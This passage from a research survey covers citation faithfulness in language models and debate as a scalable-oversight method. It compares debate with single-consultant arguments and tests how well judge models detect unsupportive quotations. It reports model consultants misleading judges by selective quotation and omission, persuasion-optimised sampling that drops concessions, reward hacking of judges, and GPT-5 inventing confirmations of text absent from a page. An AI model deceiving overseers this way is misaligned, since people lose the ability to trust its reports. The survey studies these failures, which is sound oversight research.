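Across five sizes of Qwen2.5, the share of claims from memory rose from 1.2% in the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) to 13.3% in the largest (14 billion). Llama-3.1-8B had the highest share, 15.7%. In the four models above 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory had a citation, about the same as for the other claims.

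These rates depend heavily on how far the date was moved. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6% when the date moved by two to five years, 8.2% at the standard 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. Rejecting a wildly wrong date is reasonable, so the 4.6% figure is probably the most informative. An early version of the test left the passages' titles unaltered, so a model could read "2016" in a heading above a text that now gave 2029. Correcting this cut the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

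Even the corrected test doesn't quite establish that the original citations were unfaithful. Wallat and colleagues allow a faithful model to fall back on memory when its source changes, and a model that had read 1977 in the passages might do that when the date is changed to 1952. In many cases, memory and source are each enough to produce the answer. Qwen2.5-7B could supply the number without any passages for 220 of the claims, yet for 191 of those it gave the false number when the passages contained one. The question of whether memory or source produced the original number may then have no clear answer. Abbas and colleagues accept that they are measuring resistance to contradicting evidence, at least when the new value is implausible.

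They also report that entailment models, the standard automatic check for support, couldn't tell the two kinds of claim apart. They argue that this difficulty is inherent, because a model that answers from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. That argument is sound for ordinary documents, but the experiment doesn't test it, because the researchers had removed the remembered number from every passage. The cited passage therefore didn't support the claim, and a competent support check should have caught it. The result mostly shows that the four entailment models are bad at detecting a wrong date.

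A better signal came from comparing the model's probabilities for the disputed number with and without the passages. However, on every model, at most 45% of the claims it flagged came from memory, so most flags would have been false alarms. The signal tracks what the model could have answered without the passages, which isn't the same as what it used to answer. The study also covers only numbers and models with up to 14 billion parameters.

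### How one model decides to cite

Tests of this kind compare inputs with outputs, but van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, examined the internal workings of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave the model each question twice, once with a sentence that answered the question, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with a sentence with the same structure about something else. The prompt asked for a citation only when the sentence was relevant.

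They then used *activation patching*, which copies the numbers computed by one part of the model in one run into the same place in the other run. Let $L$ be how strongly the model prefers to write an opening bracket, which begins a citation, over a full stop. The effect of copying from the relevant run into the irrelevant one is

$$\frac{L_{\text{patched}}-L_{\text{irrelevant}}}{L_{\text{relevant}}-L_{\text{irrelevant}}}.$$

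A score of 0 means that the copied part made no difference, and a score of 1 means that it fully restored the citation.

Many parts of the model each contributed a little to its preference for citing, although disrupting just one of them could remove over 60% of that preference. Early in the process, the model matched the name in the document to the same name in the question. The question is identical in both runs, yet swapping the model's internal numbers at the question's word "Uganda" was enough to restore or break the citation. The numbers at the answer, "Kampala", mattered less than van Dort and Heuss had expected. They conclude that a fairly shallow match of names can determine whether the model cites, in parallel with answering.

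Their interventions support this better than the patching does. Amplifying the relevant parts by 20% restored over 90% of missing citations and hardly affected the answers, so answering and citing must be partly separate. They overlap somewhat, because on harder questions with several documents, amplification also raised the share of correct answers from 55% to 64%.

The evidence for shallow matching is weaker because the irrelevant sentences were about other subjects, so the model only needed to compare names. Testing it on a document about Uganda that doesn't name the capital would show whether it does more than compare names. Van Dort and Heuss also studied only one small model, mostly with one document at a time, and did not trace how it produces its answers, so their study can't show how often a citation is unfaithful.

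### Why a reader might not care

Someone who wants to know whether Kampala is the capital of Uganda doesn't need to know whether the model got its answer from the source it cites. If a reliable source states it, the claim is equally well supported whether or not the model already had the answer. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) separates sources that support an output from training documents that influenced it, and holds that question answering and fact-checking need only the first kind. It points out that the supporting sources would be just as valid if a different model had produced the same words. Similarly, a historian who remembers a date and then looks up a reference for the footnote has done nothing wrong.

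This objection is right about a reader who checks the sources, but it is less convincing for a reader who sees only the one passage that the model chose. Suppose that the model has five passages, and that each independently seems to support an answer with probability 0.5 if the answer is right and 0.1 if it is wrong. If one passage is picked at random and it fits the answer, the odds that the answer is right go up by a factor of 5. But if the model already has its answer and searches all five passages for one that fits, it succeeds with probability $1-0.5^5\approx0.97$ when the answer is right and $1-0.9^5\approx0.41$ when it is wrong, so finding one multiplies the odds by only about 2.4. The passages that didn't fit had no effect on the answer. A reader who sees all five doesn't need to know how the model chose its passage, because they can count how many fit.

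### When the source and the memory disagree

Whether an answer came from the cited source or the model's memory matters much more to people who run a system than to people who read one answer. The origin changes the output only when the source and the model's memory disagree.

Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, gave models news questions with a passage that contained a planted false answer. The following rates cover only the questions about events before the models' training cutoffs, which were about half of the total. When a prompt told the models to use both the passage and their own knowledge, and to settle any conflict with the answer they believed correct, o4-mini adopted the false answer 33.9% of the time. Another prompt told the models to check the passage's reliability and then either answer from it or abstain. With that prompt, o4-mini's rate rose to 87.0%, GPT-5.1's rose from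 42.7% to 74.8%, and those of three other models rose by six to ten percentage points. So the instructions can matter as much as the model in determining whether an answer comes from the passage or from the model's own knowledge.

The quality of false evidence also affects whether models follow it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) contrasts two earlier studies. In the first, models answered from memory 47% of the time after researchers swapped a name in the passage. In the second, they followed fluent counter-evidence 96% of the time. Memory can also affect an answer without supplying it. In *MemoReason* (2026), models reasoned less well about documents when invented names replaced familiar ones, but their wrong answers were seldom the remembered facts. A yes-or-no check of whether an answer came from the source would miss this influence.

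A clinician who has a measure of support can infer that a claim is right if the guideline is right, but not how the model arrived at it. A developer who wants to trace a wrong answer to the passage that caused it could use the planting test to learn how far to trust the citations. With activation patching, the developer could find which parts of that particular model to adjust.

A hospital that is about to replace a guideline needs to run the substitution test on its own system, because the published rates come from small models and trivia questions and are a poor guide to how that system will behave. It can change a dose or a threshold in a copy of the guideline to another plausible value, then ask the same questions again. It should use the same prompt that its staff will use, given how much the prompt changed o4-mini's answers.

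## Debates in which every quotation is verified

When a claim is supported by selective quotations, an opponent who has read the source has a reason to find and quote what was left out. *Debate* relies on this incentive. Two models or people argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than they do chooses between them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie.

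Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single expert argues before the judge for an answer that may be wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that chatbot users are often in this judge's position. One model gives them an answer, they can ask it questions, and they have to decide whether to believe it.

### Human debaters

The earliest results came from two 2022 studies in which Parrish and colleagues had people debate questions from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Each side had one turn in one study and two in the other. Neither format significantly improved the judges' accuracy, according to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024). With one turn each, at least one side cannot respond to the other's quotations.

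In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) let the judge decide how long to continue. Their 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges, included 12 members of New York University's debate team. The debaters read a science-fiction story of about 28,000 characters. The judge saw only a question about the story, two possible answers and whatever the debaters wrote. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation, which the software highlighted in yellow so that the judge knew it was verbatim. A consultant, who argued for the wrong answer about half the time, got twice as much space.

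After each round, the judge stated a probability for each answer and could stop or continue. The judge's score was

$$S=\log_2 p-0.05\,t,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the judge finally gave the correct answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who declared even odds at once would score −1. After two extra rounds, a judge who gave the correct answer 90% would score −0.25, and one who gave it 10% would score −3.42.

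Judges chose correctly in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies ($p=0.04$). Debate was the only arrangement whose average score, −0.89, was better than the −1 a judge would get by declaring even odds. Consultancy averaged −1.24, because judges were sometimes confidently wrong and lost points for extra rounds. The comparison was not perfectly controlled, since the researchers added the consultancies partway through the study, after the group of participants had changed somewhat.

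Replacing the human debaters with GPT-4 removed debate's advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of GPT-4's debates and 80% of its consultancies. In the debates, 35% of the text GPT-4 quoted had already been quoted, compared with 3% for people. GPT-4 was also bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 was a consultant with the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it had the correct one. Human consultants with the wrong answer misled the judge 40% of the time.

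### Model debaters

Khan and colleagues then got models to debate well enough to help the judge. Each debate had three rounds, and in each round both sides wrote at the same time, using up to 150 words per argument. Consultants had up to 300 words per argument, so the judge read at most 900 words under either procedure. The judge was told to trust only quotations marked as verified.

The questions were about science-fiction stories from the QuALITY dataset. Every reader with unlimited time had answered each question correctly, but fewer than half of those given 45 seconds had. The wrong answer in each debate was the one readers had found most tempting. In the main test, GPT-4-Turbo served as debater and consultant, and 21 human judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions.

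| What the judge had | Human judges | Judge model |
|---|---|---|
| The question and the two answers | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| The full story | 89% or more | 92.5% |

The human figures for the question alone and for the full story come from separate tests. The consultancy figures are averages over consultants, half with the correct answer and half with the wrong one.

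Debate gave the judge model much of the benefit of reading the story. Its unrounded accuracy was 75.6%, so the share of the gap that it closed was

$$\frac{75.6-48}{92.5-48}\approx 0.62.$$

The same calculation for consultancy gives 0.13. Human judges also tended to be more accurate when they were more confident. When the researchers discarded debate judgements made with less than 75% confidence, they kept 65% of the questions and accuracy rose to 94%. Letting human judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy.

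These results may not hold for newer models. The human experiments ran from November 2023 to January 2024, and newer models have since replaced GPT-4-Turbo. Its developers had also trained it to be honest, and models with such training sometimes conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. A newer model may find the decisive passage more reliably, but it may also argue better for the wrong side.

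### What the quotations contributed

Khan and colleagues also varied what the experts could write, using GPT-4-Turbo as both expert and judge. When experts could argue but not quote, the judge's accuracy fell in both debate and consultancy, because an expert with the wrong answer could lie more easily. Accuracy was highest when experts could only quote, and letting them add arguments to the quotations lowered it.

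The explanations around the quotations therefore helped the wrong side more than the right one. A debater can't change a sentence in the story but can tell the judge how to interpret it, and string matching doesn't check the interpretation. The researchers nevertheless allowed both quotations and explanations in their main experiments, because arguments with quotations are more natural for people to read.

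The comparison used only a judge model, so it doesn't show that people would do best with bare quotations. The stories are also in the public domain, and Michael and colleagues warn that a judge model may have learned such stories in training. The 48% baseline suggests that the model couldn't recall the answers from the questions alone, but a long quotation might have helped it recognise a story.

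Judge models also sometimes accepted unverified quotations despite their instructions, so the labels protect the judge only if the judge uses them. Of the 16 human judges who answered a questionnaire, though, 13 said they based their decisions mostly on the quotations.

### Selecting the most persuasive argument

Khan and colleagues wanted to know whether better debaters would help the judge or mislead it. They made debaters more persuasive without retraining them, using *best-of-N sampling*. With $N=16$, it works as follows.

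1. The debater writes 16 versions of its next argument.
2. The quotation check marks the quotations in each version.
3. Another model, which can't read the story, sees each version beside a dummy reply from the opponent and gives the probability that it would choose the debater's answer.
4. The version with the highest probability goes into the debate.

In one example, the debater argues that a story's narrator doesn't regard a man named Gorb as a hero. A version that quotes the narrator's curt "Good-by, Mr. Gorb" received a probability of 99.98%. The probability was 95.4% for a version that included a sentence in which the narrator rejects Gorb's story but admits to appreciating his cleverness. One example proves little, but it shows how this procedure could favour leaving out a concession.

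The procedure selects only for persuasion, because nothing in it depends on which answer is correct. In consultancy, this made the judge less accurate, because consultants improved more at arguing for the wrong answer than for the correct one. In debate, it made the judge more accurate, because debaters improved more at arguing for the correct answer. Human judges were less accurate when the debaters were two weaker models, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5.

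The presence of an opponent plausibly explains the difference. When a consultant gets better at omitting a damaging passage, nobody is there to quote it, whereas a debater faces an opponent who has also become more skilled. Khan and colleagues offer another reason for the decline in consultancy. Honesty training, they suggest, had left the models worse at defending wrong answers, so they had more room to improve.

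Kenton and colleagues found a weaker effect in debates. Selecting the best of four arguments didn't significantly raise accuracy, and stronger debaters raised it only modestly. Their procedure also differed in that they generated fewer versions and had the debater model choose among them. Stronger debaters tended to help in both studies, but the size of the benefit on QuALITY is a poor predictor of the benefit on other tasks.

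### What wrong consultants left out

Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of all 161 mistaken judgements by human judges. Judges were wrong in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. In 74% of the mistaken consultancy judgements, the judge failed to get key evidence from the consultant. Michael and colleagues found the same problem in 52% of the mistaken judgements with human consultants.

These consultants often quoted real passages that seemed to support the wrong answer and avoided the passages that would have refuted it. When the judge asked for contrary evidence, the consultant often didn't provide it. Like a buyer who doesn't know how much data Milgrom's salesman has, the judge couldn't easily tell whether the consultant was hiding anything.

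Asking for more quotations wouldn't necessarily help. In the study by Michael and colleagues, human consultants quoted an average of 402 characters of new text per round, while the two sides in a debate together quoted 362. By the end, judges had seen 5.8% of the story in consultancies and 3.5% in debates. They still did worse in consultancies, because one person had chosen all the verified text they saw. Michael and colleagues suggest that consultants quoted more because judges had little other reason to believe them. In a debate, a claim becomes more credible if the opponent fails to refute it.

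### The case for an opponent

In an invented story, Captain Orrin doesn't trust his pilot. A consultant assigned to argue that Orrin trusts the pilot quotes two real sentences from the story, "He handed her the keys to the shuttle" and "You have never let me down." Readers later learn that "Orrin had drained the fuel tanks an hour earlier." In a debate, the judge should learn about the fuel tanks, provided that four premises hold.

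1. The opponent finds the sentence about the tanks.
2. The opponent quotes it before the debate ends.
3. The judge notices the sentence and weighs it correctly against the other two.
4. A quotation can show the right answer, which here requires the story to contain a sentence like the one about the tanks.

If all four hold, the judge should conclude that Orrin doesn't trust the pilot. Otherwise, the judge has the consultant's quotations and an opponent who objects to them without good evidence.

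The mistaken debate judgements show where these premises fail. The table groups the main causes that the researchers identified and gives the percentage of each study's mistaken judgements that each group accounts for. A dash means that the study didn't list that cause for debates.

| Cause of the mistake | Premise affected | Khan and colleagues | Michael and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct side used the evidence poorly | 1 and 2 | 67% | 46% |
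| The correct side didn't answer its opponent | 2 | 26% | 21% |
| The judge stopped after one round | 2 | – | 25% |
| The judge was inattentive | 3 | 25% | 38% |
| The judge relied on a mistaken intuition | 3 | 5% | 29% |
| The answer was hard to show by quotation | 4 | 26% | – |
| The answer was only implicit in the story | 4 | 14% | 4% |

One mistake could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100. The samples are also small, with roughly 60 mistaken judgements in the model debates and 25 in the human ones. Neither study reports how often the same problems occurred when the judge was right. If the correct side also quoted poorly in many debates it won, poor quotation may matter less than the 67% suggests.

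### Finding and presenting the passage

The opponent's choice of quotations is the weakest part of the argument. Khan and colleagues often found that the debater arguing for the correct answer hadn't used a sentence in the story that clearly established that answer or refuted the other side. Some debaters repeated old quotations instead of adding new ones. This happened even though the debaters had the whole story, about 7,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads). The error analysis doesn't distinguish debaters that overlooked a sentence from those that saw it and chose a worse one.

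Both research teams expect more skilful debaters to make fewer of these mistakes. Judges were wrong in 12% of the model debates, and 67% of those mistakes involved poor quotations by the correct side. If better quotations had prevented all of them, accuracy would have reached

$$1-0.12\times(1-0.67)\approx 0.96.$$

That is an upper limit, because some of those mistakes had other causes too, and a more skilful opponent would also have chosen better quotations for the wrong answer.

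Giving the debaters more rounds doesn't seem to be enough to correct misleading quotations. Khan and colleagues let GPT-4-Turbo debate for up to six rounds, and judge models did best after one or two. Weaker judge models became much less accurate as the debates continued. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three. Longer debates should have helped if the correct side usually used another turn to find the passage that a misleading quotation left out.

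A judge can err by ending a debate too soon. In a quarter of the mistakes that Michael and colleagues examined, the judge had decided after only one round, before the correct side could respond to what its opponent had quoted. Requiring at least two rounds would prevent that.

### Weighing the passage

A judge can see the right quotation and still choose the wrong answer. In the Orrin debate, the consultant might reply that captains drain fuel tanks for safety. Every quotation would still be genuine, but the judge would have to choose between two explanations without having read the scene. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a procedure can verify the right statement and still lead the judge to a debater's strategically chosen interpretation of the evidence.

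Inattention contributed to 25% of the mistaken judgements in debates between models and 38% in debates between humans. Combining the judgements of several people can make up for one judge's oversights. When Khan and colleagues combined up to six human judgements on each question and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy in debates rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. They couldn't tell how much of the gain came from correcting careless judges and how much from averaging over good and bad performances by debaters.

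Judge models also favoured longer arguments, even when these were worse, and some changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places. GPT-4-Turbo was sometimes more than 98% confident in a verdict it reversed after the swap. The researchers reduced these biases by enforcing a word limit and having the models judge each debate in both orders, but these measures did not make the models better at weighing evidence.

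The opponent's scrutiny can also harm the correct side. In 8% of the mistaken judgements that Michael and colleagues examined, the debater with the correct answer said something false and the opponent exposed it. Judges tended to vote against a debater they had caught in an obvious lie, which is usually sensible but doesn't show which answer is correct.

### Answers that no quotation can show

Suppose that Orrin never drains the tanks, and the only sign that he distrusts the pilot is that he tells everyone except her where the ship is going. A reader of the whole story would notice the pattern, but no single sentence states it. The side that says he trusts her still has its two friendly quotations, while the opponent has to show that he never tells her.

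About a quarter of the mistaken judgements in the model debates involved an answer that was hard to show by quotation. In 14%, the answer required large inferences or guesses beyond the text. This happened even though the researchers had selected questions that favour the fourth premise. For each question, every reader with unlimited time had chosen the same answer and agreed that the question was answerable and unambiguous. The problem is probably more common elsewhere, because the experiment excluded questions on which careful readers disagree.

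### Other texts, and judges that can read them

Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each and only models as judges. In three tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, and a program checked the passages they quoted from it. On these tasks, judges were more accurate after Gemini 1.5 Pro's debates than after its consultancies. Every judge model except Gemma 7B, the weakest, was also more accurate with a debate than with neither a debate nor the article. Khan and colleagues' main result therefore isn't limited to one set of stories or one family of models.

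However, every judge model did best when it could read the article. Even Gemma 7B gained more from the text than from a debate about it between two stronger models. If a hospital's judge model can read a guideline, replacing the guideline with a debate would make its verdicts worse. Debate is more useful when the source is too long or too technical for the judge to use directly.

On the tasks without a hidden article, such as mathematics and logic, debate still beat consultancy but was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone. When Gemini 1.5 Pro was also the judge, debate made it less accurate on the text-only tasks.

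### Disputed claims about COVID-19

Many people had strong opinions about masks and vaccines, whereas few have them about an obscure science-fiction story. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics as judges. They assessed claims from a set of 121, such as the claim that home-made cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. GPT-4o served as debater and consultant. It had to cite the relevant sources it was given, and the judges could question it over three rounds.

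Accuracy rose from 63.2% before the debates to 70.1% afterwards, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in consultancies. Debate's advantage was 15 percentage points for people with mainstream views and about 5 points for sceptics, and the smaller difference could easily be due to chance. Two models that classified the persuasion strategies found conflicting evidence in 67% of debates, more often than in consultancies, which is some sign that opponents were supplying what a lone adviser left out.

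People judged real claims in this study, so it extends the evidence beyond fiction. But it compared debate with consultancy, not cited arguments with uncited ones, so it doesn't show what the sources contributed. Rahman and colleagues also tested claims about climate change, but used only models as judges.

Their results also show what an opponent costs. Combining their figures for judges who initially agreed and disagreed with the consultant gives the following.

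| Whom the judge heard | Judge's final accuracy |
|---|---|
| A consultant with the correct answer | 84% of 218 sessions |
| A consultant with the wrong answer | 37% of 230 sessions |
| Two debaters | 70% of 448 sessions |

Compared with a consultant who has the wrong answer, debate cut the judge's error rate from 63% to 30%. Compared with one who has the correct answer, it nearly doubled the error rate, from 16% to 30%, because the opponent sometimes argued the judge out of the truth. If a single adviser is right with probability $x$, and judges respond to it as they did here, consultancy and debate are equally accurate when

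$$0.84x+0.37(1-x)=0.70,$$

which gives $x\approx 0.70$. Above that, the judge is right more often after hearing only the adviser.

Kenton and colleagues found the same trade-off when they let a consultant choose its own answer. On the tasks with an article, the consultant was right 88% of the time, and judges were more accurate after consultancy than after debates in which one side had also chosen its own answer. But judges found consultants about equally convincing whether they were right or wrong, and noticed wrong answers much more often in a debate. An opponent is therefore most useful when a developer wants to catch a model's mistakes or suspects it of deceiving people, and less useful when a reader wants a quick answer from a model that is usually right.

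### Debates without a hidden source

In two experiments from 2026, debaters had no text that the judge lacked. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments, including the history of supersonic aircraft. They recruited judges so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, while consultancy did not improve it. The gain from debate is sizeable, but the final accuracy is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

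Judge models had mixed results. In tests that didn't assign them a prior belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant. Newer judge models evidently don't necessarily benefit from hearing both sides.

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used expert-level questions, many of them scientific. After standard debates, judge models were right only 49.2% of the time, about the same as guessing between the two answers. Accuracy was 62.1% when the debating models could instead look for the source of their disagreement and change their minds. The researchers assume that both debating models are broadly honest, so this method wouldn't replace an opponent who exposes deliberate omissions.

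Jiang and colleagues observe that most positive findings about debate come from experiments in which the judge can't see the reference material. A verified quotation is especially useful there, because it gives the judge a piece of the missing text that neither side could have invented. But in a dispute about a difficult proof, the judge may have every line and still be unable to follow it. Training the debaters may help in such cases. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that it made a model less likely to exploit its judge's errors on mathematics problems.

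### Larger bodies of evidence

Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates in which debaters can show the judge verified evidence. Without it, they point out, a debater with the wrong answer could invent an alternative story and the judge couldn't tell. They leave open whether their method would work with much more evidence than one short story, such as the published research on a scientific question. Some of the information a model uses also comes from its training, and the model has no passage to quote for it.

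Every premise is less likely to hold when the body of evidence is larger. The opponent has to search thousands of documents instead of rereading one, and it can show a smaller share of what it finds within the word limit. Both sides can find more genuine quotations that suit them. Michael and colleagues expect hidden evidence to become a worse problem for judges in consultancy, so an opponent would be more necessary, though also harder to provide.

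In the muscle disease research that Greenberg traced, an opponent would have had to find the six neglected papers among hundreds, and the judge would then have had to weigh each against the four famous ones.

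## How well judge models and readers detect unsupportive quotations

An opponent in a debate helps only if it finds the right passage and the judge weighs it properly. A simpler method omits the opponent and, after the string match, has another model read the text and decide whether it supports the claim. Readers face the same task whenever an answer comes with quotations, although they can skip it.

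### What the checking model reads

An entailment model learns from pairs of texts that people have labelled. It is usually small and takes little compute to run, but its input length has a fixed limit, so a program has to cut long evidence short.

A judge model can read more, follow written instructions, consider the question that the claim answers and give reasons for its verdict, but developers often limit its input. In *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 to rate, from 0 to 1, how well the evidence supported a claim. They gave it the question, the claim and at most 1,500 characters of evidence, or roughly 250 words.

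The text that a checker sees limits which of the four gaps it can find, however capable it is.

| Text shown with the claim | Partial support | Quoting out of context | Cherry-picking | Model didn't rely on the passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The quotation alone | Yes | No | No | No |
| The whole cited document | Yes | Yes, if the missing context is in that document | Only omissions from that document | No |
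| A set of passages from several sources | Yes | Only if the set includes the missing context | Only if the set includes the contrary evidence | No |

Filling the last column requires a test that alters the source, not just more reading. A "yes" in the table means only that the checker has the information it needs. Three studies from 2026 measured how well checkers use that information.

### Scores that do not carry over

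Ding and colleagues compared eight automatic scorers with human judgements of whether the cited evidence supported a sentence. Some measure only similarity, for instance by counting shared words or, in the more refined BERTScore, by comparing words by their meaning in context. Others were trained to judge support, including two entailment models and MiniCheck, which was built to check claims against documents. The 1,610 main test cases came from four datasets that researchers usually treat as examples of one task.

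The study reports each scorer's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen supported claim gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unsupported one:

$$\text{AUROC}=P(\text{score of supported}>\text{score of unsupported}),$$

with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect scorer gets 1. The table shows four of the scorers and the judge model, Opus 4.8, which rated a smaller sample from the same datasets.

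| Dataset | Average evidence, words | Shared words | BERTScore | Entailment model | MiniCheck | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA | 103 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 82 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| ExpertQA | 174 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| LFQA | 321 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

The entailment model was the best of the eight scorers on AttributedQA, which has short claims, but barely better than guessing on LFQA, which has long answers. BERTScore showed the opposite pattern. A developer who tested the entailment model only on AttributedQA could therefore have wrongly trusted it on long answers.

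Long answers alone don't explain the entailment model's sharp drop on LFQA, because the same model had the best score, 0.80, on HAGRID, where answers are also long but the cited passages are short. Long evidence might explain the drop, although doubling the amount of text the model could process made no difference on LFQA. The other entailment model scored 0.72 on LFQA, so the failure reflects a problem with one model more than with the whole approach.

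BERTScore's success on LFQA is not a good reason to use similarity as a test of support. "The drug lowered blood pressure" and "the drug did not lower blood pressure" are very similar. A similarity score can do well when a dataset's unsupported claims are about something other than what the source discusses, but it should do badly when they differ from the source by one fact. Consistent with this, BERTScore scored only 0.60 on VitaminC, a set of short claims edited to differ in this way, while the two entailment models scored 0.81 and 0.89. VitaminC is only one dataset, but false claims with real quotations beside them probably resemble it more than they resemble LFQA.

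Choosing the scorer with the best average across datasets doesn't solve the problem either. Ding and colleagues picked the scorer with the best average on three datasets and applied it to the fourth, holding out each dataset in turn. On average, the chosen scorer fell short of the best one for the held-out dataset by 0.172. They advise having people label a sample of the material the checker will face, and using those labels to choose a scorer.

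The judge model always did better than chance, which makes it the safer choice if nobody has such a sample. But it cost about a hundred times as much as the automatic scorers, and 72 of its 480 ratings were missing or unusable. It also did worse than the best automatic scorer on two of the four datasets.

A second judge model can't replace the human labels either. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 labelled 160 cases and agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.83) but much less with people (about 0.47). The judge in the clinical study agreed much more closely with human annotators, but that was on clinical claims, and the result wouldn't necessarily hold for contracts or news.

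### Judging a page by its topic

A lawyer who cites a case for a specific point normally gives the page. *Is this Citation on Point?* used this convention to test whether models check the point itself or just recognise the subject. It took about 2,000 real citations from court opinions and 750 from legal briefs, and then corrupted them in three ways:

- It replaced the case with an unrelated one.
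- It replaced the case with another that the same document had cited nearby. This was possible only for the court opinions.
- It kept the case and changed only the page number.

Each model received the lawyer's or judge's paragraph, with the citation marked, and the text of the cited page. It had to answer yes or no and explain its answer. The fourteen model configurations caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases and, in court opinions, 74% to 93% of the nearby ones. They caught only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions, and 52% to 83% in briefs.

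In one example, a court quotes an earlier opinion for the rule that "statements must be analyzed in context". The test replaced the correct page number, 364, with 371, a page about competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the altered citation and wrote that the page "explicitly says" that a court must consider an alleged misrepresentation in context, but the page contains no such sentence.

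In roughly two-thirds of the wrong-page citations it accepted, GPT-5 cited an express statement that wasn't on the page. A lawyer who asks a judge model for its reasons in the hope of catching its mistakes would therefore often get an invented confirmation. The study attributes the errors to matching by topic, since two pages of one opinion usually concern the same dispute. GPT-5 may also have memorized the right page in training, which would explain some of the invented statements equally well.

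In the study, GPT-5 accepted some wrong-page citations that included a verbatim quotation from the cited case. In 92% of these, the quoted words did not appear on the page GPT-5 had just read. The figure is not GPT-5's error rate across all citations, and it does not cover the other models.

The figure is also high partly by design, because moving a citation to another page leaves the quotation behind. Still, GPT-5 approved many citations that a plain string search of the page would have rejected. A judge model should therefore be used after a quotation check, not instead of one.

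The models received a stricter prompt with instructions to look for any quoted words, judge the specific page and never claim that a page "expressly states" something unless it does. The table gives results for court opinions as percentages. "False alarms" are valid citations that the model rejected.

| Model | Wrong pages caught | False alarms | Caught, stricter prompt | False alarms, stricter prompt |
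|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.6 | 34.9 | 77.5 | 49.3 |
| GPT-5 | 55.5 | 11.6 | 68.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 59.8 | 13.1 | 73.2 | 19.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3 | 11.0 | 67.7 | 13.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5 | 4.1 | 51.5 | 5.1 |

Most citations in practice are sound, so even a low false-alarm rate can make most warnings false. Suppose a firm checks 1,000 citations, of which 50 have the wrong page. With the stricter prompt, GPT-5.4 would catch about 37 of the 50 and flag $0.195\times 950\approx 185$ sound ones, so five in six of its warnings would be false. Opus 4.6 would catch about 26 and wrongly flag 48. Someone has to read every flagged page, and a lawyer who finds nothing wrong with most of them may stop checking.

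A wrong page number is a milder fault than most in this report, because the case may well support the point a few pages earlier. Some of the altered pages may also support it by chance, in which case the model was right to accept them. The test is still good, because a judge that can't tell the right page from its neighbour isn't really checking the claim. Later models may do better, but the newer models in this study weren't reliably better. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.4 caught fewer wrong pages than GPT-5.

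### When both sides are in front of the judge

Cherry-picking is harder to test because the checker needs the omitted evidence. Xu avoided this problem by giving judge models 150 claims labelled "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking" from the AVeriTeC dataset, along with the evidence its annotators had gathered on both sides. The judges could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, was conflicting or was insufficient.

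All four newer judges often picked a side anyway: Mistral Small 4 on 21% of the claims, GPT-5.6 Terra on 29%, Claude Sonnet 5 on 30% and gpt-oss-120b on 48%. An older panel of three models did so on 19%. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The older panel answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 96%.

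The prompt already strongly encouraged the judges to use the conflicting label. It listed four situations that call for that label, told the judge not to turn a mixed case into a refutation, and gave three worked examples, all of them conflicting. When Xu cut the prompt down to the label names and a few words about each, the four judges picked a side on 59% to 64% of the claims. Other short prompts for judge models will probably produce rates closer to these.

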